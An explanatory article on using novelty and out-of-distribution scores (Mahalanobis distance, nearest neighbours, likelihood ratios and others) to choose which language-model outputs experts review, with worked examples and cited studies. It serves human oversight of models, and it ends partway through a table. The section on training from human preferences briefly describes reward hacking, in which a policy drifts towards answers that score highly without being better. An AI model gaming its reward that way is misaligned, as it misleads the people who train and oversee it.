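# Novelty and out-of-distribution scores for choosing which language-model outputs people review

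## What a novelty score is and what reviewers use it for

A novelty score measures how much a new piece of text differs from a chosen collection of examples, called the reference set. A higher score means the text is less like those examples. Reviewers use these scores to decide what to read when a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) produces far more text than anyone can check.

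Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers a day for a health-advice service, and the experts have a review budget of 200 answers. If 300 of the day's answers are wrong and the experts choose answers at random, they should expect to find about six wrong ones. They could instead read the 200 most novel answers, hoping to find more than six errors, on the reasoning that a model has had less practice with whatever is rare. This may not work, since an unfamiliar answer can still be correct.

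The figures above are invented, but the shortage of qualified reviewers is real. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. This produced 46,479 translations from a language few people can read well enough to check them. Metzger tried several signals for directing expert review, including a novelty index that rises with rare words and rare letter sequences and falls with stock phrases and close parallels elsewhere in the corpus. Scholars can compute the index from the source passage before any model translates it, but all three translations of a passage get the same score, however much they differ in quality.

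### From the day's answers to a reading list

The work starts with a reference set. For the health service this might be the 4,000 answers that the experts have already read.

Next, software turns each new answer, and each answer in the reference set, into an embedding, the vector of numbers (often hundreds or thousands of them) that a model uses to represent a text internally. Texts with similar content tend to get vectors that lie close together, so the distance between vectors can serve as a proxy for the difference between texts. In its simplest form, the novelty score is the distance from the new answer to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) writes a whole class of detectors as f(x) = d(g(x)), where g makes the embedding and d converts it into a score. Separating the two steps is useful because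 either can fail on its own. For example, if g gives nearly the same vector to an answer with a correct dose and one with a lethal dose, even a good distance measure won't distinguish them.

Once it has 10,000 scores, the service can either flag every answer that scores above a fixed threshold or rank the answers and flag the top 200. A threshold might flag 90 answers on a quiet day and 900 after a change to the product. Ranking always flags the number reviewers can handle, but it fills the list even on days when nothing odd has happened. Ranking is the natural choice for a daily queue, while a threshold suits a system that must decide about each answer before a user sees it.

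The experts then read the outputs and give verdicts. The verdicts in Metzger's scheme were valid, minor error and major error. A major error materially changes the meaning, drops essential content or, for example, reverses who did what to whom.

Last, reviewers record the verdict and add the answer to the reference set, so later near-copies score lower and the experts don't read the same oddity twice. If a wrong answer is added without its verdict, later copies of the mistake also look familiar and rank lower. The verdict can also retrain the ranking. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) compares detectors of suspicious accounting entries under an auditor's review budget. It reports that one detector, after receiving auditors' verdicts, found about 17 to 49 more anomalies per 100 reviews than its initial ranking did. The researchers injected anomalies of known types into client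 ledgers, so there is no reason to expect the same gain on prose, but the gain is large enough to make a case for storing verdicts in a form that a program can use.

### One answer, three reference sets

So far the reference set has consisted of reviewed outputs. It could also consist of training data, or of outputs known to be good.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output as its smallest distance from any document in the model's pretraining corpus. They worked with SmolLM, a family of small models whose training corpora are public, and even for these models the embeddings and search indices came to about 20 terabytes. Most reviewers outside a laboratory can't compute this score because they don't have the corpus.

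A known-good set is much smaller, and somebody has to vouch for it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter that learns what acceptable prompts look like from safe examples only, and flags whatever departs from them. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list every kind of harm in advance. The filter screens what users type, but the same idea applies to what models write.

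The same answer can score very differently against each set. One example is an answer that tells a patient to replace a prescribed blood-pressure drug with a herbal tea. The scores run from 0 (identical to something in the set) to 1 (unlike anything in the set), and the values are again made up.

| Reference set | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.06 | The web is full of such advice |
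| Reviewed outputs, Monday morning | 0.48 | The experts have never met this advice from the model |
| Reviewed outputs, Tuesday morning | 0.05 | On Monday they read thirty answers like it |
| Known-good outputs | 0.52 | No approved answer says anything of the kind |

An output's novelty score depends on what the output is compared with. Suppose a model keeps giving a faulty answer that closely resembles its training data. A reviewer who ranked outputs by distance from the training data would never see it. One who ranked by distance from reviewed outputs would see it at first, but once it had been reviewed, later copies would rank low, which is a problem only if the fault hasn't been fixed by then. Ranking by distance from known-good outputs would keep the answer near the top, along with every harmless answer on a subject missing from the approved set.

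### Training from human preferences

Reviewers' verdicts are often also used as training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements to train a language model, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action.

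A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. The layer takes the internal vector at the end of the text, which is an embedding in the sense above, and converts it into a single number. If two answers to one prompt get scores a and b, the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 1 give 88 per cent, as do 103 and 101. Training raises the probability the model gives to the choices people made.

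The reward model only approximates what people want, based on a limited set of comparisons. A policy under training can drift towards answers that get high scores without being any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is why they want to measure how far a policy's answers have moved from the comparisons that trained the reward model.

### Finding mistakes now or collecting useful labels

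A team that can read 200 answers a day may want to catch wrong answers before they do damage. It may also want labels that will improve the reward model. The team would choose different answers to review for each aim.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes active search from ordinary active learning. In active search, the value of a set of readings is the number of targets found, as when a bank looks for fraud. In ordinary active learning, the value is how accurate a model becomes once it has the labels. An answer that is 95 per cent likely to be wrong is an excellent choice for search, because reading it will almost certainly catch an error, but a poor choice for learning, because the verdict is so predictable. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule for learning, instead selects items for which the model's estimate is closest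 to 50 per cent. For a reward model, that means pairs of answers with nearly equal scores.

Reading whichever item looks worst at each step can find fewer targets than planning ahead. Garnett and colleagues show this with three items, of which a reader can open two. Two of the items are linked, so either both are targets, with probability ε, or neither is. The third is not linked to them and is a target with a higher probability, δ. A greedy reader opens the third item and then one of the linked pair, and expects to find ε + δ targets. A reader who plans ahead opens one of the linked pair first, then opens the other if the first was a target and the third item if it wasn't. This reader expects to find 2ε + (1 − ε)δ targets. If ε is 0.3 and δ is 0.4, the greedy reader expects 0.70 targets and the reader who plans ahead expects 0.88.

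Language models often produce related outputs, since one misunderstanding can appear in hundreds of similar answers. An expert who reads one answer in such a cluster learns something about all the others, but sorting outputs by score alone doesn't take this into account.

Garnett and colleagues also study a separate goal, active surveying, which is to estimate what share of the whole pool belongs to some class. A manager who wants to know how many of the 10,000 answers are wrong has this goal. The error rate among the 200 strangest answers doesn't tell them, because those answers were chosen for being strange and so don't represent the pool.

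### Neighbouring problems with similar names

Much of the research on novelty scores uses other names for them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) clarifies the terms, mostly for image classifiers.

Outlier detection picks out the members of a single set, such as today's 10,000 answers, that differ from the majority, so it needs no separate reference set. Novelty detection compares new items with a set that counts as familiar and picks out those that fall outside it. Yang and colleagues add that people looking for anomalies tend to treat what they find as faulty or fraudulent, whereas people looking for novelty treat it as something to learn from. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an item comes from a different source than the training data, usually so that a classifier can decline to label it while staying accurate on everything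 else. The distinctions between these terms are not sharp. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "novelty" for surprises within a familiar context and reserves "OOD" for contexts that are entirely unfamiliar.

The difficulty of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) text depends heavily on how much its source differs from the training data. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, trained a classifier on seven categories of news headlines. Their near-OOD texts were headlines from other categories and posts from Twitter, and their far-OOD texts were reviews of films, hotels and restaurants. They have in mind a document-processing system that hands unfamiliar documents to a person, which is close to the health service's problem. Lang and colleagues also distinguish text that differs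 in meaning from text that differs only in style or domain. A reviewer of medical advice cares about differences in meaning and will mostly find the other kind a nuisance.

Failure detection instead looks for outputs that are wrong. Lu and colleagues describe it as the search for incorrect predictions on data from the familiar distribution, where a perfect OOD detector would flag nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests ways of finding false answers to financial questions, including answers that the model gives with high confidence. With a review budget of 20 per cent of the answers, methods that use only the model's output caught between 7 and 25 per cent of the confident errors, while random selection would catch about 20 per cent. Small classifiers that use the model's internal state caught 26 to 40 per cent. The health service's experts want failure detection, but a novelty score is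 designed to detect novelty, and whether it also detects failures has to be measured.

### Measuring whether a ranking works

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The positives depend on the study, and may be unfamiliar texts in a test of OOD detection but are wrong answers in a test of error-finding. An AUROC of 0.95 for detecting unfamiliar texts therefore doesn't measure how well a score finds wrong answers.

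AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, but the experts read only the top 2 per cent. Suppose one score puts 30 of the 300 wrong answers at the very top and scatters the rest at random. The experts find about 35 wrong answers in their 200 readings, although the AUROC is only 0.55. With another score that spreads all 300 evenly between places 201 and 4,000, the AUROC rises to 0.80 but the experts find none.

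The false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection is the share of negatives flagged when the threshold is set low enough to catch 95 per cent of the positives. Even a rate of 10 per cent gives the health service's reviewers 1,255 answers to read, 285 of them wrong and 970 sound, when they have time for 200. Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Yang and colleagues count normal examples as the positives, so their false positives are the unfamiliar items that go unflagged. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the score is reversed too, but it generally changes this rate.

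Precision within the review budget is the share of the items experts had time to read that were wrong. This is closer to their experience of reviewing. Recall within the budget is the share of all the wrong items that they caught. Metzger estimates that reading the fifth of the translations with the most novel sources would catch 48.7 per cent of the major errors, at a precision of 7.1 per cent. Major errors make up an estimated 2.9 per cent of the corpus, so readers would find about two and a half times as many as in a random sample of the same size, but roughly 13 of every 14 translations they read would contain no major error. The estimates rely on labels from a panel of three language models that could compare each translation with a published human one, and Metzger checked the panel on a separate set of 500.

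Precision can make a ranking look better than it is, because thirty copies of one mistake count as thirty hits. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* therefore also scores detectors on how many types of anomaly reach the auditor within the budget, and finds that this can change which detector scores best.

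## How novelty scores are computed

Most novelty scores measure an embedding's distance from the reference set, but they measure distance in different ways, and the choice of method can reverse a ranking. We can show this by hand with an embedding of only two numbers.

Suppose the reference embeddings have their mean at (0, 0). Their variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, so a typical answer differs from the mean by about 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A broad background corpus, such as general web text, has the same mean but a variance of 4 along both coordinates. Three new answers, A, B and C, are at (3, 0), (0, 1.5) and (20, 0), so their straight-line distances from the mean are 3, 1.5 and 20. Most of the scores below rank B as more novel than A, even though B is the closest of the three to the mean.

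### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the reference set varies in each direction. For an embedding z it is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the reference mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Strictly, this is the squared distance, but researchers usually use it as the score because squaring leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example the two coordinates vary independently, so the formula reduces to dividing each squared deviation by its variance and adding the results. A scores 9 / 4 = 2.25 and B scores 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. B is closer to the mean, but it has moved three standard deviations in a direction in which reference answers hardly vary. C scores 400 / 4 = 100.

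If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), the score can be converted into a p-value, the share of reference answers that would score at least as high. In two dimensions this share is e^(−D²/2), or about 0.32 for A and 0.011 for B. The p-value is not the chance that B came from a different distribution or that B is wrong. Even if all 10,000 of the health service's daily answers came from the reference distribution, about 111 would score at least as high as B.

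Scores also depend on the number of dimensions in the embedding. With 1,000 dimensions, reference answers score 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a score of 9 would be extremely low.

Real embeddings are often not Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that every class of an image classifier's embeddings failed a standard normality test. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that in several image models, the lengths of the embedding vectors varied far more than a Gaussian fit predicts, with many extreme values. In such a model, more reference examples are at extreme distances than the formula predicts, so an example with a computed p-value of 0.001 may be fairly ordinary.

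A team can avoid the assumption by counting. It holds back 1,000 reference answers from the fit, scores them, and reports the share that score at least as high as the new answer. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets a threshold similarly. It picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sorts the n reference scores, and flags anything above the n(1 − α)th. With 1,000 scores and a rate of 5 per cent, that is the 950th. The method works for any novelty score, but 1,000 examples are too few to estimate a p-value much below 0.001. The Gaussian formula gives C a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to check with any reference set.

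Müller and Hein also found that, in the models where the Mahalanobis distance worked badly, the detector scored short vectors as familiar whatever their source. Images of a single colour, for instance, activate the network weakly and so produce short vectors, which the detector often fails to flag as novel. To address this, they divide every vector by its own length before fitting the mean and covariance. This improved detection across the 44 models they tested, but it discards the vectors' lengths. In the two-number example, A and C both become (1, 0), and no later calculation can separate them.

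The covariance matrix also needs a lot of data. For 1,000-dimensional embeddings, it has about 500,000 distinct entries. If there are fewer reference answers than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula fails without adjustment. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the Mahalanobis distance with ODIN, a method that uses a classifier's confidence, on 16 pairs of image datasets. The Mahalanobis distance did better on 12 pairs with all the training data, but on only three with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline to the covariance estimate. A reviewing team with a few hundred verdicts can expect the same problem.

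### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Much of the variation in an embedding is common to all text and carries no information about whether an answer is unfamiliar. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts it:

R(z) = D²_ref(z) − D²_bg(z)

The second term is the distance to the background, computed with the background's own mean and covariance. A scores 2.25 − 2.25 = 0. B scores 9 − 0.56 = 8.44, because a vertical deviation of 1.5 is common in the background but rare in the reference set. C scores 100 − 100 = 0.

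Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the subtraction after examining how the ordinary distance fails. They wrote the squared distance as a sum over separate directions, D² = Σ lᵢ² / λᵢ, where lᵢ is how far the example lies from the reference mean along direction i and λᵢ is the reference variance in that direction. They compared two collections of small photographs showing different kinds of object. The unfamiliar photographs stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked ordinary in the rest, yet those other directions supplied much of the total distance. This is harmful because a thousand uninformative directions add random variation with a standard deviation of about 45, which easily hides a real difference of 9. In a simulation with only one informative direction, subtracting the background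 raised AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

Subtracting gives C the same score as A, even though C would be bizarre in any collection. C is ten standard deviations out by either measure, so the two terms cancel. A corrupted answer full of stray symbols could be missed for the same reason. Teams that want to catch both kinds of strangeness can use both distances, since computing the relative one already requires the ordinary one.

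Ren and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class of the training data and used all the classes together as the background. Free text seldom comes sorted into classes, so reviewers would need to supply a broader corpus as the background. Lang and colleagues note that later researchers adapted the background comparison to translation and summarisation.

### Distance to the nearest reference answers

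Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't fit a shape to the reference set at all. Its general form uses the k-th closest reference embedding instead of the closest:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If the health service's 4,000 reviewed answers followed the example distribution and k were 10, the expected scores would be roughly 0.12 for A, 0.47 for B and 14 for C. Many of the reviewed answers would lie about as far from the mean as A, but few would lie about as far as B.

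The benefit of using nearest neighbours is clearest when the reference set has gaps. Suppose the set instead consists of two clusters of 2,000 answers, one about drugs centred at (−5, 0) and one about diet centred at (5, 0), each with a variance of 0.25 in both directions. A single Gaussian fitted to all 4,000 has its mean at (0, 0), where there are no answers. This midpoint gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, which marks it as the most familiar point possible, while the centre of either cluster scores 0.99. The distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour reverses that ranking, at about 3.6 for the midpoint and 0.05 for a cluster's centre.

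Fitting a separate mean to each cluster also solves this problem, if someone has labelled the clusters or found them with software. The usual Mahalanobis detector takes the distance to the closest class mean, which at the midpoint is 25 / 0.25 = 100. *MahaVar* (2026) also uses how the distances vary across classes, because a familiar example tends to be close to one mean and far from the others. The centre of the drug cluster is at distances of 0 and 400 from the two means, while the midpoint is at 100 from both.

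The value of k sets how many similar reference answers an answer needs before it counts as familiar. With k = 1, a single outlier in the reference set gives every answer near it a low novelty score. Tajwar and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset in which a few reference outliers lay beside the unfamiliar points, and nearest-neighbour distance got an AUROC of 0.325, worse than guessing. On another toy dataset, where the unfamiliar points were far from all the others, it got 1. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for one image dataset and 200 for another. When the reference set consists of outputs already read, k is roughly the number of near-copies that experts must read before a pattern counts as familiar. A larger k keeps a repeated mistake near the top of the list for longer, but it also keeps legitimate subjects there until they have about k reviewed answers.

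Nearest-neighbour distance treats all coordinates alike, so it is sensitive to their scale. If the software multiplied the second coordinate of every embedding by 4, B would move from 1.5 to 6 units from the mean, and its neighbours would spread out too. Its Mahalanobis score would stay at 9, because the variance and the squared deviation would both grow sixteenfold. Sun and colleagues found that raw embeddings from a standard classifier worked poorly and that it was essential to divide each embedding by its length. This division again makes A and C identical.

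### A classifier trained on both kinds of text

A team that has examples of both reference and background text can train a classifier to tell them apart and use its output as the score. If the training examples contain equal numbers of each, the ideal output is

P = p_bg(z) / (p_bg(z) + p_ref(z))

where p_bg and p_ref are the densities, meaning how thickly each collection populates the neighbourhood of z. B gets 0.94, while A and C both get 0.20. The reference set is four times as dense as the background everywhere along the horizontal axis, even at C, where both densities are almost nil. With these Gaussian distributions, the logarithm of the odds equals half the relative Mahalanobis distance minus a constant, so the two scores rank every answer identically.

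A classifier needs the background examples but not the Gaussian assumption. Lang and colleagues describe several ways to make these examples artificially. Some researchers replace phrases in familiar text, and others average the embeddings of examples from different classes. In the two-cluster case, averaging the embeddings of drug answers and diet answers produces points around the empty midpoint, where the single Gaussian fails.

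This method is weak on text unlike either collection, such as C. A real classifier has no training examples near C, so its output there depends on how its boundary happens to extend into a region without data. It could confidently give C a very low score.

### Reconstruction error

A compressor trained on the reference set learns to encode each example in fewer numbers and then rebuild it. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original z and the rebuilt version ẑ, ‖z − ẑ‖². Using it as a novelty score assumes that the compressor will rebuild unfamiliar examples badly.

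The simplest compressor uses principal components, the directions in which the reference set varies most. It keeps an example's position along the first few and discards the rest. Here it keeps only the first, which is the horizontal axis. B loses its vertical coordinate, so it is reconstructed as (0, 0) and has an error of 2.25. A and C lose nothing, so both have an error of 0. C's horizontal value is enormous, but the compressor preserves any position along a direction it keeps. The midpoint between the two clusters also has an error of 0.

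This can fail badly in practice. The unfamiliar photographs that Ren and colleagues studied differed from the familiar ones along the 120 directions of greatest variance. A compressor that kept those 120 would have measured error only in the remaining directions, where the two groups looked alike. One remedy is to add a Mahalanobis distance computed within the directions that the compressor keeps, which would restore C's 100.

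An autoencoder is a neural network that also compresses the embedding, by passing it through a narrow layer, and then rebuilds it. Training reduces the reconstruction error on the reference set. An autoencoder can capture curved patterns that principal components flatten. But training does not penalise it for rebuilding unfamiliar examples well, so a flexible autoencoder may rebuild those accurately too.

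A sparse autoencoder has a wide middle layer, and training keeps nearly all of it at zero for any one example. It rebuilds the embedding as a sum of a few learned directions:

ẑ = b + Σ fᵢ(z) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed starting vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction and each fᵢ(z) is how strongly that direction is present. A high error means the learned directions can't express the example. An example that combines familiar directions in a new way can still have a low error. If one direction represents a certain drug and another represents a large dose, an answer that dangerously combines the two may have a low error. Likewise, a direction along (1, 0) with a strength of 20 rebuilds C perfectly. Checking the strengths as well as the error would show that 20 is far outside the usual range.

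### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two neural networks. Developers give one, f, random weights and never change them. They train the other, g, to match f's outputs on the reference set. The score for a new example z is the squared distance between the two networks' outputs, ‖g(z) − f(z)‖². It should be higher for examples unlike the reference set, because g was not trained to match f on such examples.

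Whether g fails to imitate f at a novel point depends partly on f's random weights. Suppose one output of f is zero until the first coordinate passes 10, then rises by one for each unit beyond. No reference answer gets near 10, so g learns to output zero. At C, f outputs 10 and g outputs zero, so the squared error is 100. If the random weights had put the bend at 30 instead, both networks would output zero at C and the error would be zero. Giving f many outputs makes it less likely that the error vanishes on all of them, but g could still match f in regions far from any reference answer.

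Variants of the method add altered copies of the training data for the networks to contrast with the originals. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) trained detectors on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.978 with the best of four ways of altering the images, but random alterations gave 0.147, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

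### Likelihood

Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to an example, and low likelihood seems a natural definition of novelty. For a single Gaussian it gives nothing new: −log p(z) equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Language models make it more interesting, because they can score the text itself without an embedding. They process text as tokens (words or word fragments) and assign each a probability given those before it. The likelihood of a whole text is the product:

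log p(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A text's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so long texts have low likelihoods however ordinary they are. A familiar 300-token post in which every token has a probability of 1/8 has a total surprise of 900 bits. A foreign 20-token sentence with token probabilities of 1/64 has a total of only 120 bits, so it looks more familiar by this measure.

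Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* when they used long newsgroup posts as the reference set and short film-review sentences as the foreign text. The likelihood from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008. Reversing the score would have separated the two collections almost perfectly, but the team would have had to know in advance to reverse it. With longer film reviews as the foreign text, the same score had an AUROC of 0.755 without reversal. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the simplest effect of length, but other problems with likelihood remain.

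### Why foreign data can have high likelihood

The best-known failure comes from images, where every example has the same number of values, so length can't be the explanation. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model needed 3.464 bits per value to encode unseen photographs from the same collection, but only 2.389 bits per value for images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, and with 3,072 values per image the gap is about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of model gave the same pattern. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

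For a restricted class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap largely to the mean and variance of the two collections. In the two-number example, suppose a foreign source produces answers packed tightly around (0, 0), with a variance of 0.01 in each direction. Their average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 0.04, whereas the reference answers average 2. The foreign answers get higher likelihoods than the reference set because they are all close to the peak of the reference density.

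Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, density is highest at the mean, but so little volume lies near the mean that almost no samples fall there. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √1,000, or 32, from the mean. Mathematicians call the region that contains nearly all samples the typical set. A point at the mean has a higher likelihood than any real sample but is still highly unusual.

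Their test therefore asks whether the likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high. For a batch of M examples it computes

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data, and it flags the batch if the result is too large. For one answer in the two-number example, this reduces to half the difference between D² and 2. A scores 0.125, B scores 3.5, C scores 49 and the mean itself scores 1. So the exact centre of the reference set now counts as odder than A. Reviewers may find this useful, because a model that has started to produce bland, repetitive filler will probably produce text with unusually high likelihood.

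The test misses foreign data whose likelihoods are typical. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect a source whose typical set lies inside the model's, which becomes more likely as the training data become more varied. A model of general prose has a very large typical set.

Some researchers doubt that typical sets explain the failure. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different models fit the training data about equally well and that training picks only one of them, so its likelihoods far from the data deserve little trust. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also asks whether the models are inaccurate there. It notes that one family of models gives outliers lower likelihoods, but that its densities in those regions can still be wrong. If inaccuracy is the cause,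 better models might fix the problem.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model would not be enough. Density measures how much probability falls in a small volume, and any change of coordinates that stretches or squeezes the space changes the volume. If f is a reversible change of coordinates, the new density is

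p_new(f(z)) = p(z) / |det J(z)|

where det J(z) measures how much f expands the space around z.

Suppose the software replaces each coordinate with its percentile in the reference set. A becomes roughly (0.933, 0.5), B becomes (0.5, 0.999) and C becomes (1 − 10⁻²³, 0.5). The change is reversible, so in principle it loses no information. But the reference answers now fill the unit square evenly, so the density is 1 everywhere. A, B and C have the same likelihood, and the typicality test can't separate them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce practically any ranking. They also show that the densities of a normal point and an outlier can be swapped while the overall distribution stays the same. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) similarly shows, for two overlapping Gaussians, that a change of variables can move the anomalies into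 the region of highest density.

People use embeddings because distances within them roughly follow meaning, which is a reason to prefer those coordinates over percentiles. Le Lan and Dinh answer that this preference is an assumption about what counts as unusual, and that users of density scores rarely state or check it. That seems right, and it applies to distance scores as well. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any reversible linear change of coordinates, such as stretching one axis, but a nonlinear change can alter it. Even stretching one axis can alter nearest-neighbour distance.

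The formula doesn't apply directly to the probability of a string of tokens, because strings are discrete and have no volume to stretch. Le Lan and Dinh point to a related problem, which is that the probability depends on how finely the representation divides up meanings. Suppose a model gives a 1 per cent chance to a standard disclaimer with one fixed wording, and a 1 per cent chance to a piece of advice with 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording of the advice is then a thousand times less likely than the disclaimer, although the model is equally likely to convey either.

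### Comparing two likelihoods

The main response to these problems is to divide one likelihood by another. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. B is 17 times as likely under the background distribution as under the reference distribution, and A is a quarter as likely. These ratios are the same in the original coordinates and in percentiles. Effects that lower both likelihoods, such as the effect of a text's length, also largely cancel.

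Zhang and colleagues obtain the two likelihoods from models that many developers already have. One is a pretrained language model, which has learned from a huge general corpus. The other is the same model after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller collection, here the reference set. The score is

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

In practice, software adds up the differences in log probability across tokens. Fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the reference set, so a high ratio means that fine-tuning raised the text's probability only a little, or lowered it. On the newsgroup posts and film-review sentences, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.008 for raw likelihood. Zhang and colleagues point out that raw likelihood is itself a ratio, with a background that treats every string as equally likely. Most strings are gibberish, so this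 background is a poor model of unfamiliar text.

Using the pretrained model in the ratio also means guessing that unfamiliar text will be ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on legitimate text messages and tested whether the ratio could pick out spam. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio, which fell to 0.810 with a larger model. Spammers misspell words on purpose, and both models give the misspellings low probability, so the evidence cancels as it did for C. On a collection of company emails, the ratio did better, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.721 for likelihood. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* reports an even wider range when the background was built from altered training images. The ratio's AUROC on house numbers ran from 0.947 down to 0.050, depending on the alteration.

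For a model that answers questions, the team must also decide which text to use in the ratio. Zhang and colleagues took models fine-tuned on mathematics and law, asked them questions from other subjects, and computed the ratio for the question, the answer, both together, and the answer given the question. Only the ratio for the answer alone scored above 0.5 in all six pairings of their main results, ranging from 0.61 to 0.99. The ratio for the answer given the question, which seems at least as natural a choice, did well on some pairings but scored 0.0045 on one.

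### What each score needs

The table shows how much computation each method needs to score one new answer after setup, counted in multiplications where possible. The figures are for 4,000 reference answers, embeddings of 1,000 numbers each and, for principal components, 100 directions kept.

| Score | What the team must have | Work per new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Reference mean and covariance | About 1 million |
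| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus a background corpus | About 2 million |
| k-th nearest neighbour | Every reference embedding | About 4 million, fewer with an approximate search |
| Linear classifier | Examples of reference and background, one training run | About 1,000 |
| Principal components | Reference mean and 100 directions | About 200,000 |
| Autoencoder | Reference embeddings, one training run | One pass through a small network |
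| Random network distillation | Reference embeddings, one training run | One pass through each of two small networks |
| Likelihood | A language model that reveals token probabilities | One pass through the model |
| Likelihood ratio | A pretrained and a fine-tuned model | One pass through each |

The first seven scores all take little computation compared with the language-model pass that usually produces the embedding. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) rate both Mahalanobis distances low in computing and memory, well below methods that sample several answers to each question. Storage and search matter more for nearest neighbours because the reference set grows with every review, though Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images.

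Access to the model is often the harder requirement. Vashurin and colleagues distinguish methods that need a model's internal values or token probabilities from those that need only its text, and commercial providers often supply only the text. A team with only the text can pass it through a separate, open model and compute any of these scores from that model's embeddings or probabilities. The scores will then depend on which texts the second model represents as similar.

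## Which representation of the text defines novelty

One proof that the square of an odd number is odd uses pebbles. For an odd number n, n² pebbles can be laid out in n rows of n. Pairing off the rows leaves one row, and pairing off the pebbles in that row leaves one pebble, so n² is odd. This proof is correct, though few textbooks would print it in that form. A second proof looks like one from a textbook. It sets n = 2k + 1 and says that n² = 4k² + 1 = 2(2k²) + 1, which is odd. The conclusion is true, but the proof is wrong because (2k + 1)² is 4k² + 4k + 1 and the writer has dropped the 4k.

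Suppose a model wrote both, and the reference set is 4,000 correct textbook proofs. A reviewer wants the second proof near the top of the list. Its position depends on five choices the team makes before applying a distance formula. The first is whether to embed the prompt, the response, the two together, or each token separately. The second is whether to use embeddings from the policy, the reward model, or a separate encoder (a model built to turn text into vectors). Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, so the third and fourth choices are which layer to use and how to pool the tokens' vectors into one. The fifth is the encoder's training, which largely determines the distinctions it keeps.

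The table gives the likely result for six representations. These are predictions from how each one works, and a real encoder could behave differently.

| What the team embeds | Pebble proof | Proof with the dropped term |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Familiar | Familiar, with the same score |
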